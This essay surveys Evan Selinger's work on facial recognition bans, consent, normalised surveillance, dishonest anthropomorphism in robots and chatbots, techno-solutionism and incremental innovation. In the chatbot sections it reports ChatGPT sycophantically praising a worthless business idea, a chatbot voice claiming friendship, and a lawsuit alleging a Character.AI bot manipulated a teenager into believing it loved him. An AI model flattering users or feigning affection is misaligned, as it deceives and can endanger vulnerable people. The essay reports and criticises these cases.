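In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) disputed the comparison with fingerprinting that defenders of facial recognition sometimes make. They argued that a camera can capture faces from a distance, in bulk and without anyone noticing, and that a person who covers her face looks more suspicious than one who wears gloves. The photographs also already exist, and they cited a government estimate that the FBI could search about 640 million of them, including driving licence and passport photos, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. One person may appear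 in several pictures, so the difference in the number of people is probably smaller, but most people photographed for a driving licence were never suspected of anything. The company Clearview AI had collected another three billion faces from the internet without asking permission.

Their paper covers the errors too. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters in January 2020, on a false match, and held him for almost 30 hours. Elsewhere, officers without a usable picture of a suspect searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom the suspect was said to resemble. The systems also make more mistakes with women and people of colour. Selinger and Hartzog would want a ban even if the software never made a mistake. They think perfect accuracy might be worse, because officials would find the tool irresistible and use it more. The nurse may decide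 to stay at home if the system always identifies her correctly, but she has little to fear, at least as far as her politics go, from one that confuses her with someone else half the time.

### Why consent doesn't help

Many proposals for regulating facial recognition rely on consent. Hartzog and Selinger once wrote on the website of Schirn, a Frankfurt art gallery, about talks in which American companies refused to accept even a consent rule. By 2019 they had concluded that such a rule would protect hardly anyone.

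They took their framework from Nancy Kim, a law professor whose book *Consentability* sets three conditions for valid consent. The person must do something deliberate to show agreement, know what she is agreeing to, and agree voluntarily. Kim's slides, on the Kantara Initiative's website, also rank the ways an activity can threaten a person's autonomy. The conditions are stricter when the threat is more serious.

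Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argued that nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance, the use of facial recognition to identify or track people. For example, a nurse at a protest where police use facial recognition does not deliberately agree to it by walking past a camera. She can't know what she would be agreeing to, because the risk depends on which databases the police will have in ten years and who will be running the police. If the police put up a warning sign, she can refuse only by going home, so staying is a poor sign of willingness.

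Facebook offered a harder case in 2019, when it began asking users to opt in to facial recognition, because opting in is at least deliberate. In *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition*, Hartzog and Selinger (2019) still thought the offer was too tainted for anyone to truly agree to it. Nobody can tell users how often a database of faces will go wrong. This makes their consent weaker than that of patients who barely understand an operation, because a surgeon can usually tell patients how often it goes wrong.

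Selinger and Hartzog argue that even if someone met all three conditions, her consent would still conflict with an interest in obscurity that everyone shares, because people who give up their own anonymity also reduce other people's. If nine in ten marchers agreed to a scan, the camera would still have to scan the rest to determine whether they had agreed. Once it had identified the friends of someone who refused, her own name would be easier to guess, and the police might take a special interest in the few who had not agreed.

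This is the best argument in the paper, but it doesn't establish the need for a ban. If the interest is collective, a legislature can decide on everyone's behalf, and it might choose strict rules instead. The argument also applies less to some uses than to others. Selinger and Leong (2021), in *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology*, distinguish detecting a face in an image, guessing traits such as mood from it, checking it against one stored face, and identifying a stranger. A phone that unlocks for its owner only checks a face against a stored one, so nobody else loses any obscurity. To object to that use, Hartzog and Selinger need to argue that it leads to something worse.

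### Getting used to it

They claim that harmless uses train people to accept harmful ones. People scan their faces to unlock a phone, then to board a plane, then to get into a concert, and when the police scan a protest it no longer seems strange. Selinger defended this reasoning against sceptics who found it speculative in *Normalizing Surveillance*, his 2021 paper with Rhee. They used results from moral psychology to argue that once surveillance is widespread, people typically come to view it favourably. Each step would then weaken resistance to the next, the kind of mechanism Selinger and Frischmann had said a slippery slope argument needs.

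It's a better case than the story of the school activity watches, but a tendency can stop. Travellers have walked through metal detectors at airports for decades without accepting them at the supermarket. Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, ran three studies and found that Americans hold nuanced views about the government's use of the technology. People who still distinguish between uses haven't come to accept all of them, though a survey taken at one time can't show whether they are becoming more or less accepting.

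Kugler, a law professor, thinks such opinions should help lawmakers decide what to allow. Selinger disagrees because he thinks surveillance changes those opinions. Hartzog, Selinger and Johanna Gunawan made this the central argument of *Privacy Nicks* (2024). Privacy law defines violations by social norms. As people get used to cameras in doorbells and glasses, they expect less privacy, so the law protects less, and companies can install more cameras. The title alludes to death by a thousand cuts, because each loss is too small for a court to bother with.

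This version of the slippery slope argument is the most persuasive, because it holds even if people dislike surveillance, as long as they have come to expect it. It also suggests a remedy other than a ban, since judges could stop tying privacy protection to what people expect. Hartzog and Selinger have since recommended this change for privacy law generally, but they still insist on a ban for facial recognition.

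### Rules or a ban

Supporters of regulation first point to the benefits a ban would give up. In *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, Leslie (2020) is himself worried about the technology but says its defenders cite benefits such as finding missing children and criminal suspects and making borders more secure. *Law Enforcement's Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras* quotes the chief executive of Axon, which makes police body cameras, as calling it "too blunt" to write off a technology because it might be misused. A 2020 commentary from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, called bans naive because the technology, once invented, would not go away, and proposed holding the police accountable for abuses.

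Hartzog and Selinger had supplied a better argument for regulation in 2015, when they wrote that debates about government surveillance are mostly about making it hard but possible, for example by requiring warrants. A warrant rule for face searches would fit that description. Police could ask a judge for permission to look for a suspect, and other people would remain unidentified.

Selinger and Hartzog would not allow facial recognition even in an emergency, because they argue that people who accept it in a crisis will learn to accept it as routine. Selinger held to this position after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when he and the lawyer Albert Fox Cahn, later a regular co-author, published *Don't Let Cops Use the Insurrection to Justify Surveillance*.

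This argument has some merit, because a warrant rule leaves the cameras and databases in place, and a later government can repeal it. But American police have needed warrants for wiretaps for decades, and wiretapping hasn't become routine for everyone. Selinger and Hartzog even asked in 2020 why Congress had made no comparable rules for facial recognition. To justify preferring a ban, they have to show that face searches would spread where wiretaps did not. They can point out that a camera picks up everyone who walks past, not just the people on one phone line. That is a strong reason to ban live scanning of crowds, but a much weaker reason to forbid a single search, under warrant, for a missing child.

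Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, shared Hartzog and Selinger's concerns but reached a slightly different conclusion. Plutonium has a few specialised uses, such as powering instruments on space probes, under very tight control, and Stark wanted similarly tight control of facial recognition. This would rule out nearly everything Hartzog and Selinger fear. They would presumably reply that faces, unlike plutonium, are everywhere, and that the software is easy to copy.

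Several American cities had already banned their own agencies from using facial recognition when the RAND commentary appeared, and Leslie took such bans as evidence that the technology's spread was not inevitable. Hartzog and Selinger's argument for a ban depends on this, although they have also come to describe mass surveillance as nearly inevitable without one.

### The law in 2026

In 2020, Selinger and Hartzog backed a bill that would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition and withheld some funding from states and cities that didn't do the same. Congress did not pass it, and in 2026 state and local rules still largely determine whether police in the United States may use the technology, including to identify protesters. Xiang noted in *Being Seen Versus Mis Seen* that many jurisdictions had restricted facial recognition. Some restrictions have since lapsed, including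 California's moratorium on its use in police body cameras, which expired at the start of 2023.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. The Act also forbids building a face database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. It permits searches of recorded footage under certain conditions.

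This is close to what the moderate critics wanted, but it doesn't satisfy Selinger. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* (2025), he, Hartzog and Rhee argued that only a ban would be enough, and that American law and similar parts of the AI Act speed up the slide towards mass surveillance. The European exceptions will be a fair test of their theory. If they are right, governments are likely to widen the list over the next decade, and the public is likely to mind less each time.

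### Institutions

Selinger also edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018) with Jules Polonetsky and Omer Tene. Polonetsky headed the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank partly funded by companies, and Selinger was a Senior Fellow there. He probably joined after 2013, since he didn't list the Forum among his affiliations in that year's paper on big data. The Forum still has his biography under "Staff" but gives no Forum title for him, so he may no longer be a Senior Fellow.

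Corporate funding is a reason to check whether a scholar's conclusions suit the donors. Selinger's conclusions do not, at least on facial recognition, because the ban he supports would close a market. Microsoft, which has developed facial recognition, also supported the research for *Privacy Nicks*, as did the National Science Foundation.

His other affiliations are closer to the campaigners. According to the Forum's biography, he often works with organisations including the ACLU. He has been an affiliate scholar at Northeastern University's Center for Law, Innovation and Creativity; Hartzog taught at Northeastern when they wrote their 2020 paper. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that Cahn founded to fight surveillance by the police and other agencies, lists him as its Scholar-in-Residence.

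## Writing on AI and on slower innovation, 2019 to 2026

Selinger and Brenda Leong, who also wrote together on facial recognition, examined a problem with household robots that have faces as well as cameras. People will read a robot's face to guess what the robot is attending to. The answer he and Leong gave shaped much of his later writing about chatbots.

### Robot eyes

Leong and Selinger wrote about dishonest anthropomorphism, design that gives a machine human features which mislead people about what it is or does. The clearest example comes from *Averting Robot Eyes*, an earlier paper by Margot Kaminski and three colleagues. A robot can keep watching people while its eyes point elsewhere. People protect their privacy partly by noticing where others are looking, so someone who sees the robot's head turn towards the window may start typing a password, which a camera in its chest can still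 record.

Kaminski and her colleagues had proposed honest anthropomorphism as a principle for designers. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) added a taxonomy of the ways a design can break the principle and the resulting harms. The taxonomy is meant to help engineers and regulators protect consumers.

In *Block that metaphor*, Grossman (2018) reports on a conference discussion of their draft. One suggestion was to focus on abuse instead of dishonesty, since the law already forbids unfair and deceptive practices. That would be easier to enforce, but it would miss some cases. For example, a robot cat that moves like a real one abuses nobody, but its owner may assume that it monitors the household's conversations no more than a real cat would.

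### Less human, more honest

Selinger applied similar concerns to chatbots in two Boston Globe pieces listed by Rochester Institute of Technology, *We don't want chatbots to come off as people* (May 2023) and *How to stop believable bots from duping us all* (November 2024). He set out a general rule in *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog.

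Two years before that essay, ChatGPT had told Selinger that it could not form friendships. This time he asked Juniper, one of its preset voices, whether they were friends, and it cheerfully replied, "Of course we are!" He blames the change on OpenAI, which had relaxed its restrictions. He expects the big companies to make their products as human-like as they can, because people trust products they like and keep using them.

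His rule is that an AI system should have only the human qualities it needs for its job. A chatbot may be pleasant, since nobody wants an off-putting one, but it shouldn't claim to be a friend. Close imitations of people should be the exception. Designers should also build in reminders, like the warning on a car's side mirror, by having the bot disclose that it isn't human and object when a user treats it as conscious. A developer who wants to go beyond this minimum should have to show that the extra features do some good and don't create undue risks.

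Selinger worries most about manipulation. He cites Megan Garcia, who was then suing Character.AI because she believed one of its bots had convinced her teenage son that it loved him, and that this led to his suicide. As a test, Selinger also told ChatGPT that he wanted to start a company selling "shit on a stick". ChatGPT replied that the idea might be brilliant and offered a marketing plan.

The reminders are the weakest part of the proposal. Selinger opens his essay with people who thank Siri, and presumably nearly all of them know that Siri is software. If people respond socially to a machine they know to be a machine, telling them again won't help much. Limits on the features would do more, but Selinger doesn't say who should judge a developer's reasons for adding a feature.

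### Comfort and its price

The main objection to the rule is that human-like systems help people, and Selinger partly agrees. In *Seeking Existential Solidarity in the Age of AI* (2025), published four months later, he writes that a bot's words often comfort and inspire people and can make them feel seen. A company that sells AI companions could use this concession against him. Its product's core function is to comfort people, which may require a warm, human voice, so the rule seems to permit the products that worry him most.

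He can reply that comfort also creates dependence. *Robert: Humanlike chatbots are good for business, but risky for users* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Lionel Robert, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how people interact with AI, as calling dependence "problematic" but "good for business". A company therefore can't treat the hours people spend with an AI companion as proof that it helps them. The company would need to show that lonely users are better off after some months than similar people who didn't use one, and that evidence should be enough to pass Selinger's test.

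Selinger's own experiment supports another argument for human-like design. ChatGPT's reply about the stick was bad because it went along with a terrible idea, while a frank friend would have told him to forget it. A chatbot needs some of the manner of a person to disagree with a user and explain why, and a system that behaved purely as a tool might simply have written the business plan.

Selinger spends longer on another objection, that people will learn to live with bots as they did with films and novels. He replies that someone who picks a horror film knows roughly what will happen and that the monster can't leave the screen, whereas a chatbot's users can't see the company's motives. He adds that a bot adapts to whoever is typing, while a play like *Hamlet* doesn't adapt to each person in the audience and comes to an end.

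The point about adaptation to the user is the best of these, because it explains why the illusion may get stronger with use. But none of these points shows that people can't learn. Selinger's work on surveillance suggests he might worry about what they would learn, since he thinks people tend to stop objecting to things they get used to.

### Who stands behind the words

Selinger's November 2025 essay is about what readers want from a writer. He grants for the sake of argument that AI will produce ever more compelling prose, but he thinks it still won't offer existential solidarity, his term for the comfort of hearing from other people who also live in fragile, mortal bodies and can speak to struggles readers care about.

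Selinger's example is *Love's Work*, the memoir the British philosopher Gillian Rose wrote while dying of ovarian cancer. Rose wrote that a love relation has no democracy, "only mercy". ChatGPT gave him a sentence in the same style, comparing love to living under a law one did not write. He admits that it sounds profound, but nobody had loved or lost anyone to write it.

He contrasts Rose with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who has a chatbot that spreads his views. When Selinger tried it, the bot told him to consider effective altruism and support charities with proven results. He found this as convincing, or as flawed, as it would be from Singer himself, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone's experience of caring for others, whereas a memoir depends on experience. The distinction is a good one, and it still allows AI to do a lot of writing, including most textbooks and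 much of philosophy.

Fiction looks like a counterexample, since its characters never lived. Selinger cites James Baldwin, who said Dostoevsky and Dickens had taught him that his torments connected him with everyone else alive. Baldwin credited the authors, not their characters. Dickens had worked in a factory as a child while his parents were in debtors' prison, and Selinger thinks this sort of experience made Dickens notice what mattered to other people.

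But a chatbot's sentences also come from people who suffered, because it learned from their writing. If Baldwin could connect with Dickens through an invented orphan, perhaps a reader can connect with the people whose writing trained the chatbot. Selinger's best answer is that there is no one in particular to connect with, because the sentence about love draws on thousands of writers, none of whom meant it.

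A forged memoir is a harder case for Selinger. Someone who reads an AI-written life story published under a human name will get the same comfort until the truth comes out. He expects more such fakes, and more staged confessions by real people, because readers will pay for sincerity and nobody has a foolproof way to detect it. He already sees an audience forming around AI influencers and companions, and around memoirists who use voice clones to narrate their audiobooks. So existential solidarity requires both the feeling and a correct belief about who wrote the book, which the reader will often have no way to check.

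### Advice, brainstorming and what models can do

In January 2026, Selinger told readers of the Globe to use AI for brainstorming and not for advice. *In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism* (2026) records his explanation to Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, who had written the foreword to Selinger's new book. He said people increasingly ask chatbots what to do, not just for information. The companies' terms of service tell users to consult a doctor or lawyer as well, but they market the products to people who can't get or afford an appointment. Selinger would prefer systems that retrieve information and suggest possibilities but never recommend one.

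His reason is that language models "don't know what they don't know". He says that if he asked one about his options on the job market, it would list some without asking why a professor with a secure post wanted to leave.

This claim depends on what models can do, which makes it the most vulnerable of his claims about AI. By late 2026, models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Both are hard to do without noticing when an approach has failed. That doesn't prove that a model will notice what's missing from a stranger's question about his career, but a chatbot can ask whether the stranger already has a job. Testing could show how often it does so unprompted, and the result may change with every release. Selinger's complaint that the Singer bot could discuss the disgraced crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried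 only superficially is likewise about one bot.

His criticism of the companies' marketing would still apply no matter how good the advice became. So would the case against dishonest anthropomorphism, since a robot that only appears to look away is deceptive however capable it is. Better models probably strengthen that case, because a more convincing imitation misleads more people.

Selinger's point about existential solidarity should also mostly hold as AI improves, since a model that writes better still hasn't had a childhood. He sensibly limits the claim to AI "like what currently exists", which leaves room for machines of another kind. But he adds that no AI can discern what matters enough in a human life to deserve attention, relying on philosophers who think genuine empathy requires a body. This revives his old dispute with Collins over embodiment. His argument requires only that AI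 doesn't care about what matters to people, which could be true even if it identified those things very reliably.

The ban on advice would also do harm that he does not discuss. Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot at night needs to be told to call an ambulance, and could die if given a list of possibilities to think about instead. The people most likely to ask are the ones he mentions, who may wait months to see a doctor. A rule that varied with the stakes and the model's record would make more sense than a ban on all advice.

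### Solutionism

Before any of these essays, Selinger had criticised the AI boom on other grounds. His *The Delusion at the Center of the A.I. Boom* (Slate, March 2023) identified the delusion as techno-solutionism, misplaced confidence that technology can solve social problems. The writer Evgeny Morozov coined the term "technological solutionism". Mind Matters' *AI is a Tool, Not a Solution for Everything* (2023) reproduces Selinger's explanation of solutionism's appeal. He says people find it comforting to think that hard problems have easy answers, that engineering answers seem cheap, and that solutionism lets people believe engineers do better than politics. One of his examples was a suggestion that the police could solve their recruitment problem by letting candidates try out the job in the metaverse.

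He also predicted that ChatGPT users would benefit only briefly from any gain in productivity, because employers would expect more once everyone had the same help. He had earlier said the same about people who might answer email while a machine steered their legs.

In a 2024 article with Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, Selinger distinguished techno-fixes, which are technical remedies for social problems, from techno-solutionism, which is misplaced confidence in such remedies. Critics who confuse the two end up condemning every gadget meant to help. A speed bump outside a school is an effective techno-fix for dangerous driving. Thinking that enough speed bumps could replace driving tests and traffic police would be techno-solutionism. Selinger needs the distinction because the speed bumps that he and Frischmann wanted to add to online contracts are also techno-fixes.

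### Upgrades

In *Move Slow and Upgrade* (2026), Selinger and Albert Fox Cahn present an alternative to solutionism that they call the upgrade, which is incremental change based on evidence. They contrast it with abrupt, disruptive innovation. An upgrade would be decades of environmental regulation that slowly make water cleaner, rather than the release of a new, invasive species to clean up a lake. They compare an upgrade to putting a dollar in the bank and disruptive innovation to spending it on a lottery ticket.

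The book opens with a driver on an icy road whose windscreen suddenly fogs up. In an older car, the driver could have turned a knob without looking, but in this new one the driver has to look away from the traffic to find the control in a touchscreen's menus.

The car touchscreen is a good example of a bad design, but it doesn't fit the definition very well. It replaces one panel in an otherwise familiar car, and a manufacturer could easily have called it an upgrade. It's a mistake because drivers can't use it safely by feel, which someone could have discovered by testing it. The evidence matters more here than the size or speed of the change.

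Under Selinger and Cahn's test, where disruption would pose the greatest social risk, people should ask whether a less disruptive alternative is known to work. For a homeowner afraid of burglars, they recommend better locks over an Amazon Ring doorbell camera, which they say the company sold without credible evidence that it made anyone safer. Selinger also told Hendrix that people should be suspicious if nobody can name the problem a product solves, if buyers mainly fear missing out, or if the company never consulted the people it claims to help. He added that some harms never appear on a spreadsheet. For example, an employer who has an AI avatar interview applicants is, in his view, telling them that they aren't worth a conversation.

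The chapter on generative AI applies this approach to tools like ChatGPT. Selinger and Cahn describe them as sophisticated pattern-matching systems that simulate intelligence without understanding, and that haven't come close to the artificial general intelligence AI companies aim to build. Their judgement about general intelligence, made around the start of 2025, has dated badly, but their practical advice doesn't depend on it. They consider political campaigns a bad use of generative AI, and think it could help doctors write more empathetic messages to patients through online portals.

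The doctors are an interesting example because a patient who feels cared for may be responding to sentences that no doctor wrote. Selinger could reply that a real doctor still vouches for the message, which isn't true of a companion bot's messages. That defense holds if the doctor reads the draft and means what it says. If the doctor hurriedly approves forty drafts in a morning, the patient gets much the same thing Selinger warns about elsewhere.

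### The cost of waiting

Cass Sunstein, whose nudges Selinger had criticised years before, is a prominent critic of precaution. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics: Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful?* explains, Sunstein suspects that its supporters suffer from loss aversion. People hate losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they give up by refusing it. Selinger and Cahn argue the opposite, that fear of missing out blinds people to risk. Both explanations are probably right about some people, but neither shows whether a particular project is worth trying.

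Vaccines are the hardest case for the book. Selinger and Cahn argue that much of the high-tech response to Covid-19 failed, including contact-tracing apps and thermal cameras, but they acknowledge that the rapid development of mRNA vaccines was a remarkable breakthrough. Cahn told Hendrix that it rested on decades of tinkering, followed by "a bit of a moonshot" when governments spent heavily to get vaccines out fast. This is fair, but the vaccines came in time because of that spending, and the money had to be risked before anyone knew they would work.

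The test can allow for this, since no less disruptive alternative offered the same protection, and Selinger says that he and Cahn object to overvaluing moonshots, not to moonshots themselves. But the book can't show how overvalued they are. It compares case studies of failed innovation, such as the metaverse and cryptocurrency, with successful upgrades. Investors in risky projects expect most of them to fail and hope that a few will pay for the rest, so a list of failures doesn't prove that the bets were bad overall. A full comparison would also count the moonshots that succeeded and the upgrades that failed.

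Selinger and Cahn have a better argument when they object that investors keep the profits while other people bear much of the damage when a product goes wrong. Schools, for example, bought software to watch students during remote exams, and some kept using it after the pandemic. Their objection is a good reason to demand more evidence before imposing a risky product on people who can't refuse it, even if disruption is beneficial on average. It is a weaker reason to stop investors from gambling with their own money.

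### Teaching and defence work

Selinger teaches a graduate course on the ethics of AI. According to Rochester Institute of Technology, it begins with machine learning, including bias, driverless cars, drones and the effects of automation on work. It then covers what people might morally owe some AI systems, and ends with the distant future and the threats AI may pose then.

Selinger told Hendrix that students are told they must be "AI first" to get a job and must also learn to think critically, and that these demands conflict. In his view, a frightened student who needs high grades has good reason to ask AI for a five-point summary instead of reading the book, and he doesn't regard this as simple cheating. On class discussion boards, he has seen students post chatbot-written replies to chatbot-written posts. He has also seen students who are tired of this and write more than he asks for because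 they want someone to understand them.

He also advises on military AI as a member of a working group on ethical, legal and social questions at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The group contributes to AI projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes what a team at the institute did for one DARPA programme. The programme's system, which isn't a weapon, goes ahead of a patrol and uses AI to pick out possible threats to soldiers and civilians. The team's principle was to raise legal and ethical questions "early and often" during development.

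This role seems slightly at odds with his campaign against facial recognition, in which he rejects safeguards and wants a ban. It could be defended on the grounds that armies will build such systems anyway and should build them carefully, but Selinger wasn't persuaded by a similar case for regulating facial recognition in RAND's commentary. He would need to explain why advice from inside can restrain the military when he doubts that rules can restrain the police.

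In his two 2025 essays for the American Philosophical Association and the interview with Hendrix, Selinger takes no position on human extinction, superintelligence or a pause in AI development. His course covers future threats from AI, but its description doesn't show his own views on them. The title *Move Slow and Upgrade* doesn't show whether he would support a pause either, since the book is about choosing between kinds of innovation.
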